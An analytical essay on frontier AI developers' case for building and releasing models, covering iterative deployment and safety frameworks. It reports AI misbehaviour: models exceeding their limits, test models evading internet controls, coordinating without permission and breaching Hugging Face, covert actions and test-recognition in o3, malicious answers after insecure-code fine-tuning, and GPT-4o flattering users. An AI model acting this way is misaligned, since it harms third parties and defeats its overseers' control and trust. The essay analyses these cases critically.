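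Outside researchers have since done all three, at least in part. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on several thousand examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. Several open-weight models showed a weaker form of the effect, which the researchers named emergent misalignment. Later that year Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, compared with about 175 billion in GPT-3. They also found a pattern of internal activity that they could remove to suppress much of the bad behaviour.

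This work contributed to safety, and none of the researchers needed a frontier company of their own to do it. It counts most heavily against Anthropic's footnote and the idea that interesting failures occur only in the largest models. The open-weight models of 2026 are also far more capable than anything Anthropic had when it wrote the document, so outsiders can now test many of the methods that once only a frontier developer could test. They can also study the effects of scale, since some developers publish the same model in several sizes.

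Safety research on small or open models does less to answer the worry about near-human-level systems. Deliberately corrupting a small model does not show whether a much more capable one would develop hidden goals in ordinary training. If open models lag the frontier by six to twelve months, outsiders can start studying a new kind of failure only after the companies have been using the affected models for that long. That delay may be acceptable while progress is gradual, but it could be dangerous if AI systems are speeding up their own development.

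Access agreements can close part of the gap. In 2025 Apollo Research, an independent evaluation organisation, worked with OpenAI to train two reasoning models not to act covertly against their instructions. In tests designed to provoke covert actions, their rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for the larger model, o3. The models also became better at recognising the tests, which may explain some of the improvement. More recently METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the methods behind an Anthropic risk report. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators.

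Such access depends on the company's consent, and somebody still has to train the models. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a post on an online forum, claims that evidence of misaligned behaviour comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI or from visible failures in released products. The 2025 experiments are a partial counterexample, but they began with models made by large companies. The companies also know things outsiders cannot find out for themselves, such as how a model behaved halfway through training.

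The evidence supports the claim that careful researchers need access to frontier models, but a careful company is only one way to provide it. Amodei now wants a law requiring every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, which would also provide access and would weaken the case for Anthropic's own laboratory. Anthropic's better argument may be one it mentions only briefly. It wants an organisation with the practical knowledge to put new safety methods into real systems quickly, and an evaluator who can inspect a model but has no say over its training cannot do that.

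### What it costs to stay at the frontier

When Anthropic wrote its 2023 document, training a leading model cost far less than a large scientific project such as the Hubble Space Telescope. By the end of 2026, Anthropic expects to be paying one supplier of computing power, SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that this contract could reach $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. A separate agreement with Amazon commits Anthropic to at least $110 billion by April 2036, and no charity could easily meet commitments of this size.

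A company can pay for frontier research without commercial success of its own. Google DeepMind draws on Alphabet's advertising income, and Safe Superintelligence raised money before it had a product. Governments could also pay. But for an independent company that wants to train the largest models year after year, customers and shareholders are the realistic source of funding, so the premise about money is sound for such a company.

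This argument sets no upper limit on how far a company should go in developing AI. Safety research needs a capable model and enough compute for experiments. It does not obviously need everything Nathan Calvin of Encode criticized Anthropic for, including compute deals worth $500 billion, a custom chip team and heavy spending to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei treated these as ordinary in his reply. They are ordinary for a company trying to keep up with Google and OpenAI. But the argument was supposed to explain why a company worried about AI should want to keep up, so it cannot rest on the assumption that keeping up is normal.

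Seeking revenue also pushes Anthropic towards the work it considers most dangerous. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. Yet Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as a plan to automate its AI research and a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Lawyers tend to include every competitive threat in such a filing, and automating much of the research does not mean removing people from it. Even so, Anthropic has a commercial incentive to continue past the point where Amodei wants the industry to stop.

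Anthropic's product schedule shows the same pressure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) notes that after Amodei called for slower releases in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 to try to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### A break-even example

The fourth premise compares two quantities that nobody has measured. An invented example makes the comparison easier to follow. Suppose that without the careful company, the chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe is 20%. The company then enters the race and has a 30% chance of being the one that leads at the decisive moment. If it leads, the risk is 10%. If a rival leads, the risk is still 20%. The overall risk is

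0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%.

The company has lowered the risk by 3 percentage points. But suppose its presence also speeds everyone up, leaving less time for safety work, and this adds 3 points whoever leads. The total risk is then back to 20%, the same as without the company.

In general, let *p* be the chance that the company leads, *r* the risk when a rival leads and *c* the risk when the company leads. Let *s* be the amount by which the company's influence lowers its rivals' risk, and *a* the risk added by acceleration. The net benefit is

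*p*(*r* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*s* − *a*.

The company should build only if this is positive. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out acceleration, so the last column shows how much acceleration would cancel the benefit.

| Assumption | Overall risk | Acceleration that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The company leads 30% of the time, at 10% risk | 17% | 3 points |
| It leads only 15% of the time | 18.5% | 1.5 points |
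| It leads 30% of the time, but at 15% risk | 18.5% | 1.5 points |
| It leads 30% of the time at 10% risk, and its influence cuts its rivals' risk to 18% | 15.6% | 4.4 points |

The third row deserves the most attention because a company can end up in it in two ways. It may be less careful than it believes, or it may be careful enough itself but a careless rival catches up a few months later and causes the catastrophe anyway. Because the leading companies are so close together, being first will often add little safety unless the leader can use its short lead to protect everyone else.

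The example also assumes that the careful company takes the lead from rivals of average carelessness. If it mainly takes customers, staff and computing power from another fairly careful developer, whose risk would have been 14%, the benefit is only 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 points. Anthropic's founders, for instance, came from OpenAI, and the company competes with Google DeepMind for researchers.

The harm from acceleration depends on how much time the company takes away and what people would have done with it. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by 6 points, a company that brings dangerous AI forward by six months adds 3 points, which cancels the benefit in the first row. If the extra year would lower it by only 2 points, the company would have to bring dangerous AI forward by eighteen months to do the same damage. Someone who thinks safety research is progressing quickly, or that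 governments are about to act, should value each month highly and be more suspicious of the argument.

### Whether Anthropic has sped up the race

Amodei accepts the drawback that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The best evidence that Anthropic tried to limit this effect is its decision in 2022 to keep the first Claude for safety research. ChatGPT came out that November. Anthropic began offering Claude to the public in 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress.

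The decision to hold back its chatbot probably lost Anthropic business, since it might have been the first company to sell a popular one. It did not prevent the race, which began when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Critics add that Anthropic's founders had published the scaling laws and the paper introducing GPT-3 while they worked at OpenAI. Supporters can answer that this experience made the founders more careful.

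Many people who wanted AI development to go slowly concluded that Anthropic would stay close to the frontier without pushing it forward. Amodei had said on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, that companies should not race ahead or build models much bigger than everyone else's, and that Anthropic should do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". At least two people who had spoken with him privately understood the same. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that its largest version beat its peers on most common benchmarks. Critics on the forum LessWrong complained that the company had broken this understanding, or had let people believe in it while benefiting from their support. They also pointed to a 2023 fundraising presentation, obtained by TechCrunch, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the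 best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Anthropic's defenders replied that the company had never publicly promised to stay behind, and one employee said that even before joining they had not thought this was its strategy. Defenders also argued that Claude 3 was roughly level with GPT-4, which was a year old by then, and clearly ahead only on a test of graduate-level science questions. In any case, they said, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had replaced informal restraint with a written rule that let Anthropic scale as fast as its safeguards allowed. Others thought the remarks to investors and the private assurances could both be true, because a company can develop a strong model without releasing it.

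The replies answer the accusation of a broken promise fairly well. They are weaker on the complaint that Anthropic gained recruits and goodwill from an impression it did not correct, and one of its defenders conceded the point. More importantly for the argument, the replies do not show that Claude 3 left the pace of AI development unchanged. A model that only matches the best can still intensify competition by taking customers and pushing down prices. If the new written rule allowed Anthropic to push the frontier whenever it judged its own safeguards adequate, the rule did not limit the effect on rivals, and limiting that effect was why Anthropic held back in 2022.

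That debate matters somewhat less now that Amodei writes openly of Anthropic's "commercial lead". He argues instead that the company has given up parts of that lead for safety. In October he said that Anthropic had held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions Amodei cites were expensive, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

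Holding back a release slows a company's sales, but its engineers can still use the model to develop the next one. Delaying training slows capabilities more directly. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given how close the leading companies are. At the invented rate of 6 points per year, six weeks would be worth about 0.7 points if the whole industry waited. If only Anthropic waits, most of that benefit disappears, and the company may also be less likely to lead. The strategy therefore puts a company that holds back at a disadvantage.

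It is also unclear whether investment in Anthropic has enlarged the race or only redirected it. Some defenders have suggested that its investors would otherwise have backed a less careful company. Computing power is also partly redirected, because a chip that Anthropic rents this year is not available to a rival. Over several years, however, orders as large as Anthropic's pay for new data centres and chip factories, and that capacity will remain whichever company uses it.

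### The call for companies to say why they build

The 2023 LessWrong post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* proposed a test of whether the companies mean the argument. They would tell the public and policymakers that building AGI could cause human extinction, that they are doing it only because of the situation they are in, and that they would stop if the situation changed. The post's model statement included "We wish we didn't have to do this" and left a space for specific, verifiable observations that would make the company consider stopping. Such a statement would let outsiders check the first premise. If a company said it was building because of its rivals, people could ask what it would do once those rivals agreed to stop.

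Some readers replied that if only one company admitted the danger, it would lose customers to those that did not. Others pointed out that Amodei had publicly put the risk at around 25% without any obvious harm to his business. One reader noted that Altman's essay on planning for AGI already explained why OpenAI was building AGI, but not what would make it stop, and doubted whether the companies really wished they didn't have to build it. Another wanted the companies to separate their altruistic motives from the wish to benefit personally.

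Anthropic has since become more explicit about the danger. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors in its registration statement that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The companies have still published little about their conditions for stopping. OpenAI's Charter named one, a careful rival close to AGI, but Altman's newer principles leave it out. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper does not argue that Google must build because others will, so it contains no such condition either. Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He did not say what evidence would persuade him. He has also not said that Anthropic would stop if its rivals did, and it may well not, since he considers a pause undesirable.

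## Iterative deployment, or releasing systems in order to learn from them

The case for building frontier models does not require a company to release them. OpenAI makes a further argument for public release, based on what it calls iterative deployment. This means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems, so that experience with each one makes the next safer and society has time to adapt. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that if AI improves continuously, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

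Staged release is a narrower idea, in which a company makes one system, or one family of systems, available in steps and looks for misuse between them. It might begin with a small version or a small group of users. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that there is no standard timetable, although research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years. The company can also lose control of the steps. In 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through hosted access, but the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) leaked 12 days later.

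Before a company releases a system to the public, its staff run automated tests, try the model by hand and invite "red teams" to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI also runs A/B tests, giving a small number of ChatGPT users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These are a borderline case of pre-release testing, since the users are members of the public.

The claim that AI progress is continuous is a forecast rather than a policy. Forecasters usually call progress continuous if each new result fits the trend extrapolated from earlier ones. Someone could accept that forecast and still want to keep models in the laboratory, while someone who expected a sudden jump might want early releases to alert the public.

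### From GPT-2 to *Planning for AGI and beyond*

OpenAI first tried releasing a model in steps with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not publish the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It instead published a version about a twelfth of the size. Two larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

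OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions. The people they found discussing misuse showed little technical skill. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the average score was 6.07 for the version released in May, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more inclined to publish the full model. It did so even though other partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

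During the delay, two students at Brown University published a similar model, and other developers had released larger ones by November. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that once OpenAI had described its method, determined people could copy the result even if it did not release the model.

In February 2023, when OpenAI already had a popular product, Altman made the practice a general strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that OpenAI should learn by deploying weaker systems first, so that it would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". He wanted a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", partly because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He argued that the public would benefit too, since people and governments could try the systems, adjust the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low.

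Altman added that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans. He listed an unsafe race among the possible harms. He did not say what evidence would show that the balance had shifted.

### The dispute over what GPT-2 taught

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its earlier caution to its former belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, a company could only practise for that moment and would treat present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI wrote it had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now thought AGI would develop continuously, so it would learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

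Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the release of GPT-2 and co-wrote the 2019 report. He accused the company of rewriting history. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Brundage said the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap.

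The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for withholding the model and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. It used findings from the smaller versions to decide about the larger ones, which is almost exactly what it recommended in 2025. OpenAI's later account is also partly true. The company called its decision an experiment and hoped the full process would be a useful test case for developers of "future powerful models", so it was partly rehearsing. But a company can rehearse for gradual progress as well as for a sudden leap, and Brundage knew the internal discussions.

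The disagreement affects who bears the burden of proof. If GPT-2 was a case of needless alarm, the natural lesson is to release unless someone can show a danger. Brundage thought OpenAI was setting up this burden of proof, under which anyone with a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent harm. If GPT-2 was an early success, the lesson is to pause between steps even when the danger is uncertain. The lack of serious misuse cannot settle the question, because either a harmless model or a well-managed release could explain it.

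In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz similarly thinks the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, since nobody knew what such a model would do when critics were demanding its immediate release. He argues that the point of iterative deployment is to test guesses about what a model will do while the developer can still turn it off. GPT-2 fits this only partly, because OpenAI published the weights of each version and could not have recalled them, though it could have stopped before releasing the next.

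### What the argument needs

Iterative deployment makes AI safer only if five conditions hold. Progress must be continuous, failures must appear when people use the systems, and the damage must be repairable. The lessons must also apply to the next system, and the company must have no safer way to learn them.

MIRI, the nonprofit that wants an international halt, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written by a staff member who did not claim to speak for the whole organisation. The staff member objects that continuous progress need not be slow, and that a predictable trend can still lead somewhere unmanageable within a few years. OpenAI itself forecast that the world after AGI would probably be "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s", and that the transformation would start within a few years. They can't see how such a transition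 would be gentle.

This objection succeeds against any claim that continuity is enough. Iterative deployment requires the changes between systems to be small enough for people to learn from each one before the next arrives. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the method works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible sudden changes within OpenAI's own products. OpenAI can fairly answer that the world coped with all of these, but that is less reassuring about systems that speed up AI research. Altman wrote in 2023 that such systems could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly".

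Nate Soares of MIRI, who commented on a draft of Altman's essay, thought that the changes he expected would be sharp whether or not OpenAI had deployed weaker systems first, and that a company would still get only one attempt at some problems. Altman had written in the draft that deployment would avoid such situations, but in the published version he claimed only that it would "minimize" them. The new wording is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether any of the remaining one-shot problems could be fatal.

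The best supported of the premises is that failures show up in use. Users try things that no tester imagined, and OpenAI's tests have repeatedly missed behaviour that appeared soon afterwards. But this evidence comes from systems whose failures people can notice. Mowshowitz worries that a more capable model whose safety training had failed would also be better at passing safety tests and evading monitors. If so, months of trouble-free use would be little evidence that the model was safe.

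Whether the damage can be repaired depends partly on how the company releases the model. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and Mowshowitz thinks a company can responsibly take more risks with this "closed" form of release than when it gives away the weights. But withdrawing a model does not undo all its effects. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" for a great increase in spending on AI, which OpenAI could not have reversed by switching the chatbot off. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected to gradual rollouts, telling Nolan that they might expose the public to harmful behaviour before the company had fully dealt with it.

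MIRI's author applies the same point to the risk of human extinction. OpenAI made "embracing uncertainty" a principle and promised to learn from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The author replies that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, uncertainty is a reason to wait, and scientific honesty doesn't oblige anybody to run an experiment that might be fatal. The author goes too far in claiming that OpenAI treats building frontier models as the only source of meaningful evidence, because the word "just" leaves room for theory. OpenAI also accepts that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release. Both sides therefore agree that learning by release must stop at some point, but they disagree about how early, and about whether a company that profits from release will recognise that point.

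In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's promise to an oil company's promise to act once climate change becomes a real threat, and asked whether the threat would become real at a single, easily noticed point. Soares had already told Altman that the clause about changing plans was too vague to follow. Mowshowitz, who at the time supported iterative deployment "subject to proper precautions", considers it valuable only if the developer also uses it to learn when to stop.

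OpenAI accepts much of the objection that lessons from one model may not carry over to the next. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and warns against assuming that current training will produce aligned systems by default. MIRI's author adds that in 2023 OpenAI said its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. Experience in running a service, such as how to monitor it and withdraw a bad update, probably transfers better than findings about one model's character.

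The claim that there is no better way to learn is the weakest of the five. Soares pointed to research on how models work inside, which doesn't require customers. He also thought that if companies stopped advancing capabilities, alignment researchers would have many years of work to do on existing models. Alexander reported that the alignment researchers he had spoken to already had enough work and would prefer to understand current systems before the next generation arrived. The argument for release is much stronger when the aim is to learn how millions of people will use a system or how their jobs and habits will change, because such research can't show this.

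### Three cases

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive acts. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test for flattery, and it released the update because of the positive reactions. It saw the problem by Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

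The quick withdrawal is evidence for iterative deployment. OpenAI found a failure in use, reversed it within days and promised to make such behaviour a reason for blocking a launch. It also realised how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which is hard to discover in a laboratory. But the company could have learned about the flattery before launch by listening to its testers. User feedback can also mislead a company, because what people like is not always good for them. The update included an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this contributed to the flattery because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

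In 2026 OpenAI applied the same idea inside the company by giving some staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model sometimes acted outside the limits set for it, in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused its use, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something unacceptable. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

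OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The case supports learning from use in small, monitored steps. It is much weaker support for public release, since no member of the public used the model. If anything, it shows that a company can find new failures through use by its own staff first. The results come from OpenAI's own account, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the replay.

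On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators connected some of its other models to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. During internal cybersecurity tests, the models had got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, coordinated with one another without permission and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that no human directed these actions and that a research model OpenAI had never intended to release was responsible for most of them.

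The Hugging Face breach undermines an assumption behind iterative deployment, that the company controls when a model first affects the outside world. The breach arose in testing, so it is not evidence that releasing models is dangerous, but it does mean that a model can now affect the outside world before anyone decides to deploy it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had since said their own models hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

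The Hugging Face breach also bears on whether lessons from public products carry over to testing, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's public products had safeguards that the tests lacked. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software to the same kind of test, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A supporter of iterative deployment can reasonably say that experience with products had produced good protections and that OpenAI failed to use them where they were needed. The same was true of monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

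People inside OpenAI had also seen warnings. A team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. Iterative deployment depends on information reaching someone who can stop the work, and here it did not arrive in time. By late August, when OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", it had paused some training and delayed a model's release. It wrote that it would pace the growth of capabilities when necessary. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was describing separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. This is a considerable change from the 2025 statement, which treated release as the main source of danger.

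The incident and the long-horizon model together raise the question of what OpenAI would accept as evidence against iterative deployment. The method has worked if a model behaves well in use, or if it misbehaves and the company catches it. A failure that the company misses should count against the method. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident suggests that the company partly accepts this, since it now treats strong containment as a condition of learning from a model.

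David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that "the time for trial and error is over", as The Business Times' *'Time for trial and error is over'* reported. He wants frontier developers to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

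The comparison is awkward for OpenAI because in 2025 it cited aerospace and nuclear power as models for its layered defences. Those industries learn from accidents, but their regulators also demand strong evidence of safety before operation, and their engineers understand reactors and aircraft far better than anyone understands a large language model. It is hard to see how a developer could meet that standard today without going much more slowly.

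### Learning and revenue as motives

A company can both learn from a release and earn money from it, so profiting does not refute the argument for iterative deployment. However, the two motives would lead to somewhat different behaviour.

| | A company releasing mainly to learn | A company releasing mainly for revenue | What OpenAI has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Researchers, testers and a varied sample of users | Paying customers, and free users who may become customers | Research partners got GPT-2 early. Ordinary ChatGPT users got the flattering GPT-4o |
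| How widely | Until more users add little information | As widely as cost and law allow | 500 million people a week used ChatGPT by spring 2025 |
| How fast | After people have absorbed the lessons of the last release | When the product is ready or a rival moves | Nine months for the GPT-2 family, under four months from ChatGPT to GPT-4 |
| When something fails | Pause, investigate and publish the findings | Restore the service and limit the damage to its reputation | Withdrew the GPT-4o update in days and published an explanation |

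The number of conversations a company needs in order to learn about a failure depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose that it happens in one conversation out of *N*. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*, which reaches about 95% when *n* is three times *N*. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a company would need about 30,000 conversations, which a modest trial could supply. A failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations would take about 300 million, which only a mass release could supply. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so ChatGPT probably reached 300 million conversations within days.

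Wide release is therefore a good way to find very rare failures, but most early learning needs far fewer people. The calculation also assumes that someone who sees a failure will recognise it. The GPT-4o trial had enough conversations, but OpenAI misread what its users' approval meant, and a trial ten times as large would probably have given the same false reassurance.

Altman's other purpose, social adaptation, complicates the comparison because it also favours wide access. People can hardly get used to a technology that only researchers can use. The speed of release is better evidence, since learning and adaptation both require time between releases. Alexander pointed out in 2023 that a real gradualist would release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped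 Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and begun preparing GPT-4, although nobody thought society had adapted to either chatbot.

Alexander also suggested two reasons why a sincere company might hurry. It might want to build a lead that it could use for safety work later, when the systems are more worth studying. It might also hope that an early, limited disaster would persuade governments to act in time. He was sceptical of both, partly because rivals kept catching up. Either reason could explain the pace, but OpenAI's public argument was about learning from releases.

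Mowshowitz's judgement fits this record best. He described OpenAI's iterative deployment as "primarily a business case, the same as everyone else's", and added that in 2025 the safety case happened to support the same decision. OpenAI has learned useful things from its releases, and its staff may well believe that they release systems in order to learn, but commercial pressure explains much better why the releases come so close together. A company's choices are more informative when learning and revenue favour different decisions. OpenAI's treatment of the long-horizon model counts somewhat in its favour, although pausing a model that it was not selling cost it much less than withdrawing a product would have.

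### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Anthropic has based its case mainly on studying large models in-house, which does not require selling them. In its argument, public release is mostly a way to gain money and influence.

Google DeepMind comes closer to OpenAI's view of progress. In their 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as compute and research effort grow smoothly, and they infer that developers can test and correct their safety methods as they go. This argument supports improving the methods step by step, whether or not Google releases its models.

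OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ more in their reasons for releasing models than in the releases themselves. Anthropic and Google both kept bringing out new models in the autumn of 2026, even after Amodei had called for a slower pace. If learning determined when OpenAI released its models, its schedule should differ from those of its two rivals, which emphasize learning much less. The schedules are much the same, which suggests that competition is the main influence on when all three release their models.

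## Responsible scaling and who decides when to stop

If competition largely decides when the companies release their models, something else has to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The companies' safety frameworks are meant to do this. They are written policies that tie dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a company must have before it goes further. Anthropic adopted the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

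### How a safety framework works

The company first names a capability that would make a model dangerous, known as a capability threshold. It then tests whether any of its models has reached the threshold. If one has, the company must put certain safeguards in place. The framework should also state what the company will do if the safeguards are not ready, because otherwise nothing in it would require the company to stop.

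Biological weapons are the simplest case. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets one threshold at an AI system that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards include programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic turned on these protections in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its newest model had reached the threshold.

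The threshold for automated AI research is much harder to apply. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to cause further acceleration. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. If better algorithms and more compute normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, the doubled pace would make it 81 times more effective. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown that had other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

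Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear measurement will act late.

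On 10 November, in an amendment to its registration statement, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement. The day before, in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements lag, but Anthropic has not published enough of its forecast for outsiders to check it.

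At this threshold Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and better tests of its defences against misuse. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its systems could plausibly reach the threshold as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of these goals by then. It completed its work on misuse testing in October, ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But as of May its targets were January 2027 for the central records and July 2027 for a broad improvement in security. Unless Anthropic finished these early, it reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready. Its current policy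 does not generally require it to stop in that situation.

### Who decides and who can see

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how the company should respond to it. They also made the final decision under the 2024 version of the policy, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The two inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after approving a report. The board and the trust must also approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already impose. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an external review, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. These powers could restrain a hasty chief executive, but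 probably not founders and staff acting together.

The public sees a redacted version of each risk report. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and external reviewers receive an almost complete one. The reviewers may publish their criticism but cannot block a model. Anthropic must arrange an external review if the report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. It must also arrange one if the trust asks, though that review may be private.

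Redactions can also limit what a reviewer can tell the public. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the report's many redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but they also mean the most important evidence about acceleration will often stay secret. Anthropic has since let in a team of six embedded evaluators, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). They can see more, but they have no power to stop a model.

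OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep the decision inside the company. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at its "High" level of danger, and while it is still developing a model at its "Critical" level. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide whether the developers have made an adequate case that a model is safe to release.

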